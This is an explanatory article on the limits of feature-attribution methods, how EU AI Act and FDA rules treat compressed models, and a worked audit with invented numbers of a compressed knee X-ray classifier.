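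The auditor must decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output responds to this feature" and "it does not", using only the scores. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting a response, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would achieve 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

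Two models can have the same integrated gradients scores for an input but respond differently when that input changes. Suppose two models each take one feature, with input $x=1$ and reference $x=0$. Model A always outputs 0. Model B's output falls steadily from 0 at $x=0$ to −1 at $x=0.8$, then rises with a slope of 5, so it is 0 again at $x=1$. Integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 0 in both models, but raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 leaves model A's output unchanged and raises model B's by 0.5.

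The score correctly gives the difference between the output at the input and at the reference, which is zero in both models. It does not show that small changes to the feature have no effect. The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, but it does distinguish the models here, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so real networks might be easier to judge. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, measured the effect on the output and checked whether the attribution scores had predicted it.

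SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. But the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and an auditor would usually ask about a whole region, such as a tag. These experiments do not measure how well attributions work for regions.

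Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. If its output cannot change by more than $L$ times the change in a feature, an auditor can test $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the original. To detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$, this gives a sensitivity of

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

with no false alarms. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost rises steeply when several features can change together, and the researchers estimate that ten features would need about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

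### Using explanations to find hypotheses

Direct tests need a hypothesis, and explanations can suggest one. Auditors can't test every possible feature of a photograph, and they may not think of the one that matters. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that a classifier of religious newsgroup posts relied on the word "Posting", which few auditors would have guessed.

An auditor can check a suspicious map quickly. If it highlights the hospital tag, the auditor can erase the tag from some X-rays, add it to others and see whether the model's answers change. If they do not, the map was a false alarm. A map that highlights nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because the auditor has no particular feature to test and the explainer may have failed to highlight one.

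For visible signals, Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise auditors to choose inputs that contain the suspected signal and to explain the class that the signal might favour. For compressed networks, the regions where the old and new maps differ most are a natural place to look for hypotheses.

### EU and US rules on changed systems

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, when such a system undergoes a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after the system's release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

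Compression is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. A provider that included an INT8 version in its original assessment can release that version without a new assessment. Unplanned pruning after the original assessment requires a new one if it affects compliance, for example by making the system less accurate or robust. A change in attribution maps alone would probably require a new assessment only if compliance depended on the maps.

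A distributor, user organization or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system may also take on the provider's obligations, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A hospital contractor that compressed a network to fit older equipment might be in this position.

CERRE, a Brussels think tank, reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems. A law firm's summary, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives the compliance deadlines as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those subject to product regulation.

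Article 86 of the Act covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organization makes using the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. A person who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organization of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

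Article 86 does not require an attribution map or set a standard for measuring an explanation's accuracy. It also does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device, such as the knee scanner. But if a bank used a compressed model to refuse a loan, a map of the original model would be a poor basis for explaining the decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations required by law are useless unless someone can verify them.

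In the US, many medical devices need 510(k) clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) advises manufacturers when a change requires a new clearance. The main test is whether the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. As in the EU, the answer depends on the compression's effect rather than the technique.

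Several parts of the guidance bear on compression:

- A new 510(k) is likely necessary if the change could significantly affect clinical performance, or if it creates a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control.
- Rewriting a core algorithm completely may require one even if the performance claims stay the same. Distillation into a new architecture seems closer to this than INT8 rounding does.
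- Passing routine tests does not remove the requirement if the risk assessment finds that the change could have a significant effect.
- The manufacturer must compare the changed device with the last version the FDA cleared. If three rounds of pruning each lower accuracy by 0.5 points, the relevant loss is 1.5 points.

In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer adds a new measurement to the display of a brain monitor. The change requires a new 510(k) because an error in the measurement could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. A misleading attribution map could do the same, so the FDA might treat maps similarly. A manufacturer whose device shows maps to doctors would therefore have good reason to assess how compression affects the maps.

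Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to authorize changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that they describe each planned change, the method for making and testing it, and its benefits and risks. A new version issued in August 2025 has the same three parts.

A plan for an INT8 version might set a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum score on a removal test. Under the 2024 text, a version that missed these targets would deviate from the plan, and the manufacturer would probably need a new submission to release it. Both FDA documents are nonbinding recommendations.

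### A worked audit

This example uses invented numbers. The auditor of the knee scanner has the original network, the INT8 version that the manufacturer ships, and 200 X-rays chosen at random from those the scanner has processed. The manufacturer also supplies five full-size networks, trained with different seeds, that are as accurate as the original.

The auditor runs LIME on every network with the same settings but a new random sample each time, and always explains the score for arthritis. The auditor scales each map to length one and calculates the squared distance between pairs of maps, which is 0 for identical maps and 2 for maps with zero cosine similarity. To correct for LIME's sampling, they subtract half the squared distance between repeated runs for each of the two networks.

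| Comparison | Average squared distance | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, two runs | 0.06 | – |
| Shipped network, two runs | 0.08 | – |
| Original and shipped networks | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Original and reseeded networks | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Repeated runs on the reseeded networks also differ by 0.06 on average. If the corrected distance between the original and shipped networks has a standard deviation of 0.20 across images, the standard error over 200 images is 0.014, and the distance of 0.18 is far too large to be sampling noise.

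Quantization changed the maps less than half as much as retraining does. This comparison shows how large the change is, but it does not make the original network's maps valid for the scanner, so the auditor should stop using them as evidence about the shipped network. It is still unknown whether the new maps are any better.

To find out, the auditor runs a removal test on the shipped network. They blur the 20% of each X-ray's patches that a map scores highest and record how far the network's confidence falls. They do this with the shipped network's own maps and with the original's maps, and repeat the test with a random 20% of patches. The table shows two possible outcomes, both compatible with the distances above.

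| Order of removal | Fall in confidence, if the new maps are informative | Fall in confidence, if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped network's own maps | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Original network's maps | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.12 | 0.18 |

If the differences between rows have a standard error of 0.02, the new maps in the middle column clearly identify patches that matter to the shipped network. The original network's maps identify these patches less well, which suggests that the two networks rely on partly different regions. The auditor can use the new maps to describe the shipped network and can examine where the two sets of maps differ.

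In the right-hand column, neither set of maps does better than random removal, so the auditor should not cite either as evidence about the shipped network, even if the maps look sensible. The auditor could try another explainer or another way of filling the removed patches. If the maps still do no better than random removal, the auditor will have to rely on direct tests.

Suppose the new maps are informative and highlight the hospital tag in 30 of the 200 X-rays, while the original's maps highlight it in only two. To test whether the tag affects the networks' answers, the auditor takes 100 X-rays that have no tag and that both networks classify as healthy, adds the tag, and counts how many answers change to arthritis. The auditor then repeats the test with a plain grey label of the same size.

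| Added to the X-ray | Original network, answers changed | Shipped network, answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | 4 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Grey label | 3 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The shipped network responds to the tag itself, not just to any object in the corner. The original hardly responds to either, so auditing only the original would have missed the problem. This evidence comes from the network's outputs on altered X-rays, so it would hold even if the maps had been uninformative.

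The auditor should have tested the tag even if the maps had not highlighted it, because hospital tags are a well-known risk in X-ray data. A sample of 200 can also miss rare problems. If a misleading feature appears in 1% of X-rays, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 contains it.
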